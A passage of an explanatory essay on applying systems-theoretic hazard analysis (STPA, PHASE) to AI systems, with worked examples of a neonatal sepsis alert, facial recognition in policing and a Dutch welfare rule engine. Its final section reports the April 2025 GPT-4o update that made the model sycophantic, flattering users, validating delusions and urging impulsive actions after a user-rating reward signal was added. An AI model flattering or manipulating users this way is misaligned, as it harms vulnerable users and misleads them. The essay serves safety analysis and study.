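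Rismani and colleagues found that this product's team could set the filter's threshold but could not see its effect, because the team received no feedback from the filter on finished pictures. They also describe teams that reuse old thresholds from a different product because they lack the time or knowledge to change them. In such cases, someone has formal authority over the filter but nobody exercises it.

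### How fine the map should be

For a first round, Rismani and colleagues recommend a diagram with three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions. The joined sepsis map is larger, so a beginner would do better to start with the clinician, the alert and the infant, and add the development side later. Leveson and Thomas set the minimum at one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

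They then add detail in stages. Their aircraft map begins with a flight crew and a wheel braking subsystem. The next version shows an automatic brake unit inside that subsystem, and a later one splits the unit into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller. At each stage they assign responsibilities before adding commands and feedback. A coarse map is quick to draw and shows broad problems early, such as a team with no feedback, but it doesn't show what happens inside each box.

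In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that most analysts map these systems in too little detail. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learning components. All 31 mapped the system in operation, but only two also mapped its development, and none mapped the inside of the model. Qi and colleagues object that the cause of a machine learning failure may lie in the data, the training or the architecture, which a map of operation will not show.

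Their alternative, DeepSTPA, adds two sets of control loops. One follows the data lifecycle, from preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. The other treats the model's layers, the successive stages of computation in a neural network, as parts of the control structure.

The hazard analysis was tried on an automatic emergency brake for cars in which a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the braking signal. The map of operation shows that the network might not give the correct signal. The lifecycle map adds possible reasons, such as a developer leaving a secondary goal out of the reward function. The layer map adds others. For instance, a convolutional layer scans its input through a small window, and it passes on too little information if the window or its steps are too large.

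Qi and colleagues compared their analysis with other researchers' published STPA of emergency braking. They rated the older analysis as finding hazards and causes "partially" and their own as finding them "comprehensively", but they also rated their own as high in time, cost and difficulty, and the older one as low. These ratings are the developers' own judgments, without counts of hazards or hours to support them. As they acknowledge, adding boxes to the control diagram will nearly always produce more causes, and the comparison does not show how many of the extra causes mattered.

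The case for mapping the lifecycle is still strong, because a map that starts at the bedside would not show the contaminated training data in the sepsis example. But an analyst doesn't need a new method for this. Rismani and colleagues found a faulty reward function in the insulin case with the ordinary four steps of STPA, by drawing a second boundary around the design process and putting the developer on the map, although Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify such a fault without the lifecycle loops.

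The case for mapping layers is weaker. A layer has no goal and no choice of actions, so it hardly qualifies as a controller under the four conditions. The developer, who is already on the lifecycle map, chooses the size of its window. Even for one fault inside the network, a wrong estimate of the reward that an action will bring, the remedies Qi and colleagues propose are all changes to training: more varied data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, replay of past experience, and extra reward signals. Layer maps may help engineers who already suspect a particular part of a network, but they can't help with the sepsis alert, which is a linear regression and has no layers.

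A practical rule is to split a box when different people can change its parts, or when its parts receive different information. This rule would split the alert, because a hospital might let ward staff adjust the alarm threshold while only the development team can retrain the regression. A single box called "alert" would not show that ward staff could change the threshold without knowing that the developers had changed the model.

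### Collaboration and influence

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that framing interaction as control and feedback limits how well an analyst can capture collaborative decisions and social influence, and that PHASE inherits this limitation from STPA. For example, two physicians may reach a diagnosis together without either controlling the other.

In the storyboarding case, the analysts list the finished video as an automated controller and "send a message" as a control action. A video may well influence its viewers, but it does not supervise them or have authority over them, so this is not control by Leveson and Thomas's criteria. The analysts had a real concern, that viewers might form false or harmful beliefs, but they could only record it on the map as a control action.

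The sepsis development map has the opposite problem. Many of the unsafe actions and causes that Rismani and colleagues found there involve developers who made decisions without timely advice from clinicians. But the map shows that advice as a horizontal arrow, so the analysis records the lapse as a badly timed decision by the developers. The map has no control action for the physician's side of the collaboration, under which late or wrong advice could be recorded.

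The method can represent some relations between equals. Leveson and Thomas allow controllers at the same level to communicate, and they warn that two controllers who share a process may each assume the other is dealing with it. *Engineering a Safer World* has a section on coordination among controllers in its classification of accident causes. This covers a message that never arrives or a task that two people each leave to the other, but it covers persuasion less well. If a respected senior physician jokes that the alarm is always wrong, junior staff may stop trusting it, even though she has given no order and every message on the map still arrives.

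An analyst can record that distrust in the junior physicians' mental models, but must first think of it. Harrington, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2025 MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, warns that analysts without much expertise in human factors may fail to identify critical unsafe interactions between people and technology. Harrington keeps STPA and adds a process that leads such analysts through the relevant human-factors concepts when they look for causes. That should help with the junior physicians' distrust, which is a belief. It is less clear how it would help with the two physicians deciding together, because that problem concerns the arrows in the control structure.

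## From the map to unsafe actions and their causes

Few commands are dangerous in every situation, so in the third step of STPA the analyst looks for a command together with the circumstances that make it dangerous. Such an unsafe control action can arise in four ways:

- The controller does not give the control action.
- The controller gives it, or gives a wrong version of it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
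- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up for too long.

The question about duration applies only to actions that continue over time. A course of antibiotics can end too soon, but an order for a blood test happens at a single moment.

A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the source (the controller), the type (one of the four ways), the control action, the context, and a link to a hazard. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a tip sheet from a Japanese association for embedded systems, recommends them as a template for beginners and illustrates them with an example from Leveson and Thomas. An aircraft's autobrake (source) provides (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal take-off (context). The linked hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing the speed beyond which it is too late to abort. The statement needs the context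 because the crew want the same command on landing.

Analysts vary the checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) splits the four ways into six in a worked example of a hiking-trail recommender. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) replaces the question about duration with the question of whether the controller applies too much or too little. That suits machine learning well because many of the developers' decisions are about quantities. For example, an alarm threshold can be too high, or a rule for excluding records can be too strict.

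### One order on the ward

Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the sepsis alert, spread across the relationships between physician and laboratory, physician and infant, and alert and physician. For the control action of ordering a blood culture, they note that a physician may fail to order one when the infant needs it, order one needlessly, or order one too late or too early. The table applies these four errors to the physician's decision after an alarm, with illustrative contexts.

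| The clinician's order | Context that makes it unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The alarm has sounded and the infant has sepsis | Late diagnosis |
| Given | The alarm was false and the infant is well | Needless antibiotics, if a contaminated sample looks positive |
| Given, but for the wrong test | The infant has sepsis and the test cannot show it | Late diagnosis |
| Given too late | The infection has had hours to spread since the alarm | Late diagnosis |
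| Given too early | The infant has sepsis, but the culture cannot yet show it | Late diagnosis, if the clinician trusts the negative result |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Does not apply to a single order | None |

The premature order is easy to overlook. The alert is meant to sound before the disease is advanced enough for a culture to detect it, so a hospital that told staff to order a culture as soon as the alert sounded would prevent missing and late orders but cause more premature ones. The hospital would also need a rule about repeating the test.

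The contexts describe the infant's true condition, whatever the clinician believes. A clinician who sees a healthy-looking infant and orders nothing may be acting sensibly on the information she has. Her action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard, even if she was careful.

### Why the order never came

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe control action. Rismani and colleagues expect to find at least two to five loss scenarios for each. Three scenarios could explain why a clinician orders nothing even though the alarm has sounded and the infant has sepsis. The details are invented, but each kind of cause comes from Rismani and colleagues' analysis.

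The clinician may have a wrong mental model of the alert. Because the alert is meant to sound early, a true alert will often concern an infant with no visible symptoms. A clinician who thinks the alert means that symptoms are already visible will examine the infant, find none and dismiss the alert.

Feedback may be missing between the data team and the model team. Suppose the data team deleted the readings taken while nurses were handling the infants, because they were noisy, and did not tell the model team. The model was not trained on such readings, so on the ward it raises an alarm whenever a nurse turns an infant over. After twenty false alarms, the clinician assumes the next one is false too. Rismani and colleagues found missing feedback between teams to be a common cause across their cases, partly because model developers often use datasets that another group collected at another time.

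The model itself may be faulty. Developers who tune a model for overall accuracy can produce one that is poor at early detection or works worse for some patients. If it underestimates the risk in the smallest infants, the alarm may sound with a score barely above the threshold, and a busy clinician may decide to wait. If the score falls below the threshold, no alarm sounds. The analyst records that under a different unsafe control action, in which the alert fails to warn of a high risk.

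The clinician's behaviour is the same in all three scenarios, but the remedies differ. Training her to take alarms seriously would help if her mental model is wrong, but it would do little about false alarms and might lead her to treat more healthy infants.

A diagnosis can be late even after a correct order, for example if the laboratory loses the sample. Jatho and colleagues therefore also ask why an otherwise safe control action might lead to a hazard. PHASE defines loss scenarios as the circumstances that lead to an unsafe control action, so an analyst who took that definition literally could miss the lost sample.

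The fourth step depends more on the analyst's imagination than the third does. The third step has a checklist and a fixed sentence form, whereas Rismani and colleagues describe brainstorming their loss scenarios while going through the elements of the map. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, set out to give scenarios a formal structure like that of unsafe control actions, starting from a small number of high-level scenarios. He wanted the results to depend less on who does the analysis, and reviewers to have a way to find gaps. Without such a structure, a long list of scenarios is weak evidence that the list is complete.

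### Malfunction, poor design and failed coordination

Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions in their three case studies into three groups. They also observe that, in AI systems, whether an action is unsafe often depends more on the social setting than on technical timing.

The most common group of unsafe actions is functional, meaning that the controller malfunctions. For example, the pump of an artificial pancreas does not release the required amount of insulin at a given time, and the patient's blood sugar rises. These actions mostly lead to safety-critical and performance-related losses.

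Another group comes from poor design decisions or misuse. In the storyboarding case, the product team designs filters to clean the image generator's training data. An overly aggressive filter for non-English content removes a disproportionate share of the pictures and captions. The filter works as designed, but the dataset represents fewer cultures, and the generated pictures may too.

The last group comes from failed coordination or communication. The team responsible for ethical requirements has too many reviews at once and delivers its requirements for the training data late. The product team then goes ahead with default or outdated filters, and harmful pictures stay in the dataset. The company's launch date, not a physical process, sets the deadline, so the requirements could be on time if managers moved that date.

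The groups are useful prompts, but they classify causes, which belong to the fourth step. The same unsafe action can therefore fit more than one group. For example, Rismani and colleagues class a wrong alarm from the sepsis alert as functional, but if the developers set the threshold too low, the alert is working as designed and the fault lies in their decision. A pump may deliver too little insulin because it is blocked or because the learning agent set the dose too low, so an analyst who settles on "malfunction" too early may replace a pump that works.

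### From causes to requirements

The simplest way to get a safety requirement is to reverse the unsafe control action. For the missing order, this gives "the clinician must order a blood culture when the alarm has sounded and the infant has sepsis". The clinician can't follow that rule, because nobody knows yet whether the infant has sepsis. A workable rule has to refer to something she can observe, so it would require her to examine the infant after every alarm and either order a culture or record why she is waiting and when she will check again.

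This is still a high-level requirement. According to SoS-VO's *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides that draws on Leveson's work, analysts get high-level requirements from unsafe actions and detailed ones from the scenarios behind them. Rismani and colleagues distinguish technical, institutional and regulatory requirements for machine learning, but leave the work of deriving them outside their guideline. For the three sepsis scenarios, an analyst could write:

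- Technical, for the faulty model: the alert must detect sepsis as early in the smallest infants as in the others, within a margin that the hospital sets before testing.
- Organisational, for the missing feedback: the data team must give the model team a written list of the records it removed and the reasons, and the model team must report back any false alarms that it traces to those gaps.
- Regulatory, for the wrong mental model: before approving the alert, the medical-device regulator must require a trial showing that clinicians respond correctly to alarms for infants who look well.

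The technical requirement leaves the developers free to collect more records, change the features or use a separate threshold for small infants. Jatho and colleagues recommend wording requirements this way, to express the need for better control without prescribing a solution. The team can then decide whether to redesign the system to remove the risk, monitor the risk or train people to avoid it.

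A hospital cannot give orders to a regulator, so if the regulator is outside the system boundary, the regulatory requirement is only a proposal. The hospital could still run the trial itself. That would turn the proposal into an organisational requirement for that hospital, but it would not protect infants elsewhere.

New requirements also create new control actions, which the analyst has to examine in turn. For example, Hong and colleagues first added a dashboard to their trail recommender so that an operator could monitor performance. When they examined the new design, they found that nothing ensured that the operator would look at the dashboard regularly, notice a problem or keep paying attention after many notifications. They then added automated alerts, a process for tracking and eliminating false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. The sepsis requirements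 need the same examination. If clinicians have to write down a reason every time they wait, some will probably order a culture just to avoid the paperwork.

### A wrongful arrest, traced to a missing measure

Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a notional facial recognition system for police investigations. Four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert did the analysis without access to the police version of the system or its data. They used patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and public technical documentation. They identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, and focused on the development team's decisions.

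In one of their scenarios, the system is given a photograph of a suspect and proposes a person who closely resembles the suspect but did not commit the crime. A witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police obtain a warrant for that person's arrest. Jatho and colleagues trace this to an unsafe control action early in development, when the team did not define measures of success that account for social and ethical effects. The hazard is that an investigator has unjustified confidence in the results, and the losses include justice, the arrested person's opportunities and trust in the justice system.

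An analyst can now reverse the unsafe action to get a requirement. Before choosing the data, the development team must set a limit on how many people the system may wrongly match at the scale at which the police will use it. The scale matters because even a small error rate can affect many people. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a system with 99.9% accuracy, if used on each of roughly 5.4 million adults in New York City, would misidentify 5,400 of them on average.

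For other decisions, reversing the unsafe action is not enough. If the team never updates the database of faces, the photographs become outdated as people age. But an update may add mislabelled photographs or give someone a chance to tamper with the database. A requirement to update the database therefore has to cover both how often the team adds photographs and how it checks them.

Jatho and colleagues do not write out such requirements. They call the finished table a scaffolding for building them, which is fair. For another system in the same paper, a risk score for prescription drug abuse, they claim more, calling the table a "ready made list" of actionable requirements. But in many entries they say only that not doing something is hazardous, and give no context beyond the stage of development. Someone still has to decide when the rule applies, who must follow it and how to check that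 they did.

They also write that their analysis produces the wrongful-arrest scenario "mechanically". The four questions do make it hard to skip the measures of success. But these ways of failing were already well known, as they acknowledge, so the example does not show that the method would find unfamiliar ones. The chain of causes leads to the developers partly because the analysts chose to study them. The investigator who trusted the match and the judge who signed the warrant could also have prevented the arrest.

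### What a traceable chain can establish

STPA records how each loss scenario leads to an unsafe control action, then to a hazard, and finally to a loss. Every control action belongs to a controller on the map. Rismani and colleagues claim that these links form an accountability chain between a harm and the people who can mitigate it. They see this chain as an answer to responsible-AI practitioners' common complaint that they lack systematic methods for connecting particular harms with ways to reduce them.

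If an infant dies after a late diagnosis, investigators can start from the missing order and go through the three scenarios. If the clinician misunderstood the alarm, investigators can trace the problem to whoever trained her and whoever designed the screen. If the data lacked readings taken during handling, they can trace it to the data and model teams. If the model underestimated the risk in small infants, they can trace it to the developers who trained and tested the model.

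But the analysis lists only possible scenarios. To establish what happened, the investigators need evidence from that night, such as the time of the alarm, the score on the screen and the number of earlier false alarms. If the hospital did not store this evidence, the investigators may be unable to tell which scenario occurred. A hospital that wants traceability therefore has to add record-keeping to its requirements.

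Jatho and colleagues point out that analysts can also follow the chain from each requirement back to the unsafe control actions and losses that prompted it. If a new manager wants to abolish the data team's list of deleted records as pointless paperwork, she can look up the death it is meant to prevent. This benefit is more certain because it depends only on the analysts' own records, rather than on reconstructing an accident.

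Harms with joint causes are a harder test of the accountability claim. Rismani and colleagues mention a harm caused by a gap in the data together with a user's misunderstanding, and the sepsis alert could cause such a harm. The training data contain too few very small infants, so the model gives one of them a score just above the threshold when it should be far above. The clinician thinks the score measures how ill the infant is, but it measures how likely sepsis is. She takes a score near the threshold to mean a mild illness and waits, and the infant dies.

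Better data would have produced a high score, and the clinician would have ordered the culture despite her misunderstanding. She would also have ordered it despite the low score if she had understood that any alarm meant sepsis was likely enough to test for. Either correction would have saved the infant, assuming that a prompt culture would have led to treatment in time. A component test of the model might find the gap in the data, and an interview with the clinician might reveal her misunderstanding, but the analyst needs both on the same map to see how they combine.

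The chain shows that four groups each had a control action that would have broken it. The data team could have included more small infants in the data, and the model team could have tested the model on them separately. Hospital management could have trained the clinician, and the designers of the screen could have labelled the score.

Asking whether the infant would have lived if someone had acted differently can't divide the blame between these people, because the answer is the same for all of them. Blame also depends on what each person knew, what they had a duty to do and what they could reasonably have done. The data team may have included every small infant in the hospital's records. The clinician may have asked for training and never received it. A manager who refused to pay for more data may deserve more blame than either, although her decision is further from the death.

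The answers to those questions come from contracts, professional standards, law and moral judgment, which the control structure does not contain. But the hospital can settle some of them in advance. Rismani and colleagues suggest using the analysis to hold specific roles responsible for adequately controlling particular subsystems. If the hospital had made the model team responsible for testing the model separately on small infants, and given it the time and records to do so, skipping the test would breach a known duty. Otherwise, investigators would know only that the team could have run the test.

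## Who draws the map, and what it leaves out

An analyst can trace a harm only to people and organisations that are on the map. The clinical map of the sepsis alert omits parents, for example, so it cannot represent a case in which a mother notices that her baby has stopped feeding and nobody tells the physician. Every map leaves things out, and whoever draws it decides what to omit. In most of the examples so far, researchers drew the map using documents or help from developers.

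In August 2026, Íñigo de Troya, Maurus Enbergs, Neelke Doorn and Roel Dobbe of TU Delft published *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a study in which outsiders helped draw the map. It examines Avola, software that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use when deciding whether a resident is eligible for welfare benefits.

### A rule engine with the same mapping problem

Avola is a business rule engine, not a machine learning system. People translate the written welfare laws into rules, and the software applies those rules to a resident's data. A contractor called Bizzomate developed the software, and legal experts check the translation. Nobody trains Avola on past cases, so the study can't show how to map a training set.

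The mapping problem is still the same, because most of what has to be mapped lies outside the software. Avola recommends and a caseworker decides, much as a physician decides how to respond to the sepsis alert. Both tools depend on records that may be wrong, and for both the analyst has to find out who can change the software and whether those people ever learn of its mistakes. The same questions arise for a black-box machine learning model that officials in a major Dutch city once used to detect fraud. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* identifies five types of hazard that the model could have introduced, and criticises research on explaining models for rarely considering the institutions that use them.

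The Avola researchers started from the city's algorithm register, a public list of 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. Avola's entry covers the data it uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. The entry gives only the word "Yes" for each of two risk assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

### Six maps merged into one

Eight people took part. Four worked for the municipality, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations. The study had five stages:

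1. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff about the register and Avola.
2. They drafted a preliminary map from the register entry, internal documents and the interviews.
3. The ombudsman and civil society staff discussed in a workshop what they expected from the register.
4. Six participants annotated the preliminary map, two municipal staff in one workshop and the four outsiders in another.
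5. The researchers carried out the STPA analysis, using a single map that they had merged from the six.

Each mapping workshop lasted three hours. After a short example from a different welfare system, participants received a large paper copy of the preliminary map and a worksheet with 11 questions, such as what was missing from the map and where they would place themselves on it. They worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes for another 40.

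| Group | Added to the map | Asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society staff | Complaints through the data protection authority, the EU's AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman | What Avola's incident reports contain; who took part in the risk assessments; who holds Bizzomate to account |
| Municipal staff | The aldermen who commission and approve Avola; the city council, ministry and parliament above them | No questions reported |
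| Ombudsman staff | Youth support organisations; counsellors who can help residents | Whether residents know which data Avola uses; which department handles freedom of information requests |

Participants mostly added what they dealt with at work. Municipal staff knew that the aldermen rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. Civil society staff knew that freedom of information requests are a tool for journalists and researchers and are too difficult for most residents.

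Civil society staff also asked when the municipality had carried out the risk assessments, whether it had repeated them, and whether they still applied to the version of Avola in use. Nobody can tell from the register. A "Yes" without a date or version number can stay on the website however much the developers change the rules. The problem may go beyond the register. In their interview questions, the researchers mention two insights from the fundamental rights assessment: the city had no procedure for managing changes, and monitoring tools were missing or unfinished. Without such a procedure, nobody may be responsible for deciding whether a new version needs a new assessment.

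### The caseworker who agrees with a wrong recommendation

The participants did only the mapping, because the researchers thought the full method too complex for a workshop. The researchers then wrote four loss scenarios. One grew out of a note by a member of the ombudsman's staff, who had written on the map that Avola's check against government records could fail because the data were out of date. The scenario is hypothetical:

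1. A resident's record is out of date, perhaps because she has not reported a change or because a server has failed.
2. Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong record and recommends refusing benefits.
3. The caseworker has the final say but sees no reason for doubt. She thinks Avola simply applies the law and so cannot have the faults of systems that learn from data.
4. She approves the recommendation, which is the unsafe control action.
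5. The resident loses benefits to which she is entitled.

The register lists the caseworker as the safeguard against such errors. One civil society participant objected that it can't show the conditions caseworkers decide under. Caseworkers may be short of time, and one who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. Agreeing is less work, and if those staff check only the disagreements, a caseworker who wrongly agrees will get no feedback.

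No caseworker took part in the study, so nobody could confirm that caseworkers feel this pressure. The municipality could find out by comparing how often they overrule Avola with how often they should.

### Complaints that nobody adds up

The second scenario starts when the resident complains. The municipality passes her complaint to her caseworker, who may correct the decision. If so, the resident gets her money, but the cause of the error remains.

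Suppose Avola contains a mistranslated rule about shared housing, and 60 residents a year complain about the result. If the city has 30 caseworkers, each sees about two of these complaints a year and can easily take them for isolated mistakes. Someone who looked at all 60 would notice the pattern and ask Bizzomate to correct the rule.

The researchers found no sign that anyone does this. According to the fundamental rights assessment, the municipality did not track error rates, and errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Bizzomate receives incident reports, but civil society staff could not tell whether these describe residents' cases or are only technical logs. So it is possible that nobody requests a change to the rule and the wrongful refusals continue.

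In the control structure, the feedback reaches caseworkers, who cannot change the rules. It may never reach the product owner, the municipal employee who manages Avola's development. One remedy would be for someone to sort complaints by the rule behind each decision and report the totals to the product owner.

The researchers write that their loss scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone. That is probably true, but the workshops were not the only other source. The fundamental rights assessment, which the municipality let the researchers read, showed that nobody tracked errors. An expert with that document and no workshops might also have found the complaints scenario, and the study did not test this. The note about out-of-date records is better evidence for participation because it came from a participant.

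### The ombudsman staff's objection

The ombudsman staff added the least to the map and had doubts about the exercise. One said their work was about the human interest, whereas mapping a system was "a completely different way of thinking". The other pointed out that the contact between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The staff were more interested in how a decision affects a resident than in how the system works.

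*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* concedes that a system map can't tell the human story and is unlikely to address the concerns of the people affected. But the researchers think mapping is worthwhile even apart from the safety analysis, because the participants' questions made the experts review their assumptions.

The objection also matters for the safety analysis, because a map can show that a resident loses her benefits but not that she then falls behind with the rent and stops opening letters from the city. By that point she is unlikely to file a complaint, so even a perfect count of complaints would probably miss her. An analyst who learns this from her story can look for feedback that doesn't depend on her complaining, such as checking a random sample of refusals.

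Starting from one person can also reveal a fault between organisations. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) describe a citizen who kept suffering from wrong decisions. When officials brought everyone involved together, they found that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that issued it.

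### Is every abstraction a political choice?

Computer scientists call leaving out detail "abstraction", and they could not write large programs without it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that abstraction can make technical fixes ineffective or inaccurate when researchers try to make machine learning fair. One of several traps they described is the framing trap, in which a model is judged apart from the people who use it. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text, gives the example of a judge, whose decision may be unfair even if the model's prediction was fair.

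De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), a team that included three of the Avola researchers, extended this argument from models to whole organisations. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* defines a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical context and therefore causes problems when people use it in the setting it was made for. Designers first simplify the setting so that they can work on the problem elsewhere. They then bring the finished tool back to the setting, where the things they left out are still present.

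Their example is a tender from the Dutch public employment service, UWV, for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. UWV wrote that standardised data would improve the quality of the results, but it set no measure of quality and no minimum. A supplier could therefore meet every written requirement with a system that works badly for some groups of jobseekers. UWV covered privacy and security in detail but did not mention discrimination law, a way for jobseekers to complain, or the explanations caseworkers would need to give useful feedback.

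Nobody had built the system yet, so these are predictions of harm. Anti-discrimination law would apply whether or not the tender mentioned it, and de Troya and colleagues acknowledge that UWV may already have a complaints procedure. But a supplier who has only the tender may not design the system to account for either.

De Troya and colleagues conclude that abstractions are political because whoever has the power to draw the boundary imposes their own priorities, sometimes unknowingly, on everyone who has to live with the result. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) makes the related argument that researchers who worry about extinction, inequality or accidents each inherited their idea of risk from the history of their own field, and that their tools reflect it.

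"Political" seems too strong a word for some omissions. An engineer who leaves the satellite off the first map of a remotely piloted aircraft may be making a mistake, but she is not putting one group's interests above another's. Leaving parents off the sepsis map is different, because they would suffer the loss and may see signs that the staff miss. One way to tell these two kinds of omission apart is to ask whether the people who bear the consequences would object if they knew, but an analyst often can't answer this without asking them.

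Misabstraction also helps only a little in finding what is missing. De Troya and colleagues tell analysts to name the omitted factor and then trace its consequences, but someone has to think of the factor first. In the tender, discrimination was easy to think of because researchers have documented it widely in hiring. De Troya and colleagues accept that their framework won't reveal every omission.

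### What insiders leave out

Even people who work with a system every day can draw an incomplete map of it. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) asked people who design and manage machine learning models in the financial industry to draw the main steps of their work. The resulting map runs from experiments through deployment to operation, but it concentrates on technical parts and leaves out most of the surrounding organisation. This does not show that the participants were unaware of the rest, because people who are asked for the steps in managing a model will naturally draw technical steps.

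Delfos and colleagues asked a broader question. They interviewed 12 Dutch public professionals at ten organisations, including data scientists, managers and supervisors, about the risks of machine learning and ways to reduce them. The answers fell into five categories:

- organisational complexity;
- an underdeveloped safety culture;
- a lack of knowledge;
- poor data and algorithms;
- the complexity of the system.

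So these insiders did look beyond the model. A manager at a supervisory agency, for example, said that checklists make people stop thinking and saw a danger in overlapping responsibilities.

Delfos and colleagues then compared the answers with system safety theory and found four elements missing. The interviewees did not discuss explicit safety goals and constraints, or how systems tend to drift towards higher risk. They knew that factors outside the technology matter, but treated biased data as a problem to solve inside the model, even though the bias often starts with how people record the data. They also wanted clear responsibilities, but said little about developing a control structure to assign them.

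Some interviewees described citizens as controllers of the government's systems. Delfos and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because citizens do not meet the four conditions for control. They can't see the risks, they don't understand how the systems work, and they have too few means to prevent harm or take action. In Avola, too, a resident's right to complain does not give her control over the software.

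The four gaps are weaker evidence than the five categories. The interviewers asked general questions about risks, so an interviewee who did not mention safety constraints may still use them. The researchers also started from a list of system safety concepts when sorting the answers, which made the answers likely to fit the theory. They acknowledge that their study can't show that systems theory is the best way to look at machine learning. Dobbe co-wrote this study, PHASE, the Avola study and the paper on misabstraction, so these works do not confirm one another independently.

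### What more participants can change

More participants can fill factual gaps in the map. If an analyst leaves out a complaints route because she has never heard of it, someone who uses it can add it. Outsiders are especially useful here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* points out that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models.

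Someone still has to choose what matters, however many people take part. In the Avola study, the researchers chose whom to invite, drew the map that everyone annotated and merged the six versions. They also chose the losses, which is probably the most political step. Their first loss, that a resident is denied benefits for which she is eligible, takes the eligibility rules as given. A participant who thought the rules unjust could have said so on the map, but the analysis would still have counted a correct refusal under an unjust rule as a success.

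The study also included no residents or developers. The researchers left out developers because they were mainly interested in the register. Instead of residents, they invited people who already act on residents' behalf and have the expertise to make a case. This is sensible, because a resident may know that the city has wronged her without knowing how to prove it. But ombudsman staff mostly meet people who have sought help, and may know less about those who gave up.

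Inviting everyone would produce a larger map, which someone would have to simplify again. It also would not settle disagreements about what parts of the map mean. Municipal managers may see the checks on caseworkers who overrule Avola as protection against arbitrary decisions, while a civil society organisation may see them as pressure to agree with the software. A merged map can hide this disagreement by showing the checks as a single box.

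Participation can make such choices visible if the analyst keeps a record of them. The merged Avola map uses colours to show which group contributed what. An analyst could also record which additions she rejected and why. If parents on the neonatal ward asked for a way to report changes in their baby and the physicians refused because they feared too many false reports, a later reviewer could find the decision in that record and reopen it.

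Outsiders who see what the register leaves out still have to persuade the responsible politicians to expand it. The civil society staff could point out that the city publishes nothing about Avola's errors, but only the municipality and its contractor can start counting them.

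## How deployed systems change

Even with a date and a version number on a risk assessment, the civil society staff could not have been sure that it still applied to Avola. Avola could apply the same rules for years while caseworkers no longer had time to check its recommendations, or the city began using it for another benefit. Either change could cause wrongful refusals that the assessors had no reason to consider.

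Rismani and colleagues group changes such as updates, retraining and expanded use into one class of loss scenario, which they attribute to emerging and evolving capabilities. This class is too broad to show an analyst which part of the map to check, because retraining alters the model, whereas expanded use can change who depends on the model without altering it. The table separates five kinds of change by what the analyst would have to redraw.

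| Change | Example | What changes in the control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain or replace the model | The sepsis regression gets new weights | The alert's process model; the clinician's mental model of the alert goes out of date |
| More people use the model, or use it for more purposes | A hospital extends the alert to infants born at term | New controllers, controlled processes and contexts |
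| The model adapts in use | The insulin agent revises its dosing rule | The agent's control algorithm, and often its process model |
| People or surroundings change | A new disease fills the wards | The controlled process, a person's mental model, or the feedback |
| An unchanged model gets new tools or settings, or turns out to do more than people knew | The alarm starts ordering blood cultures | New control actions; after a discovery, only the analyst's map |

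Rismani and colleagues suggest recording a change in a model's output in a control action, a change in its internal representation in a process model, and a change in how developers evaluate it in the feedback loop. Recording output changes in a control action works only where the model is a controller. For an optional sepsis alert, a change in output belongs on the feedback arrow instead.

### A retrained model: GPT-4o in April 2025

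GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported users' delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to restore the earlier version.

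OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the April update. OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, using reward signals that rate its replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

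OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Offline evaluations scored the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations for deployment tracked sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a release. They covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide, but looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
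- In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not listed sycophancy as something to look for, and some testers worried more about tone and style.

OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

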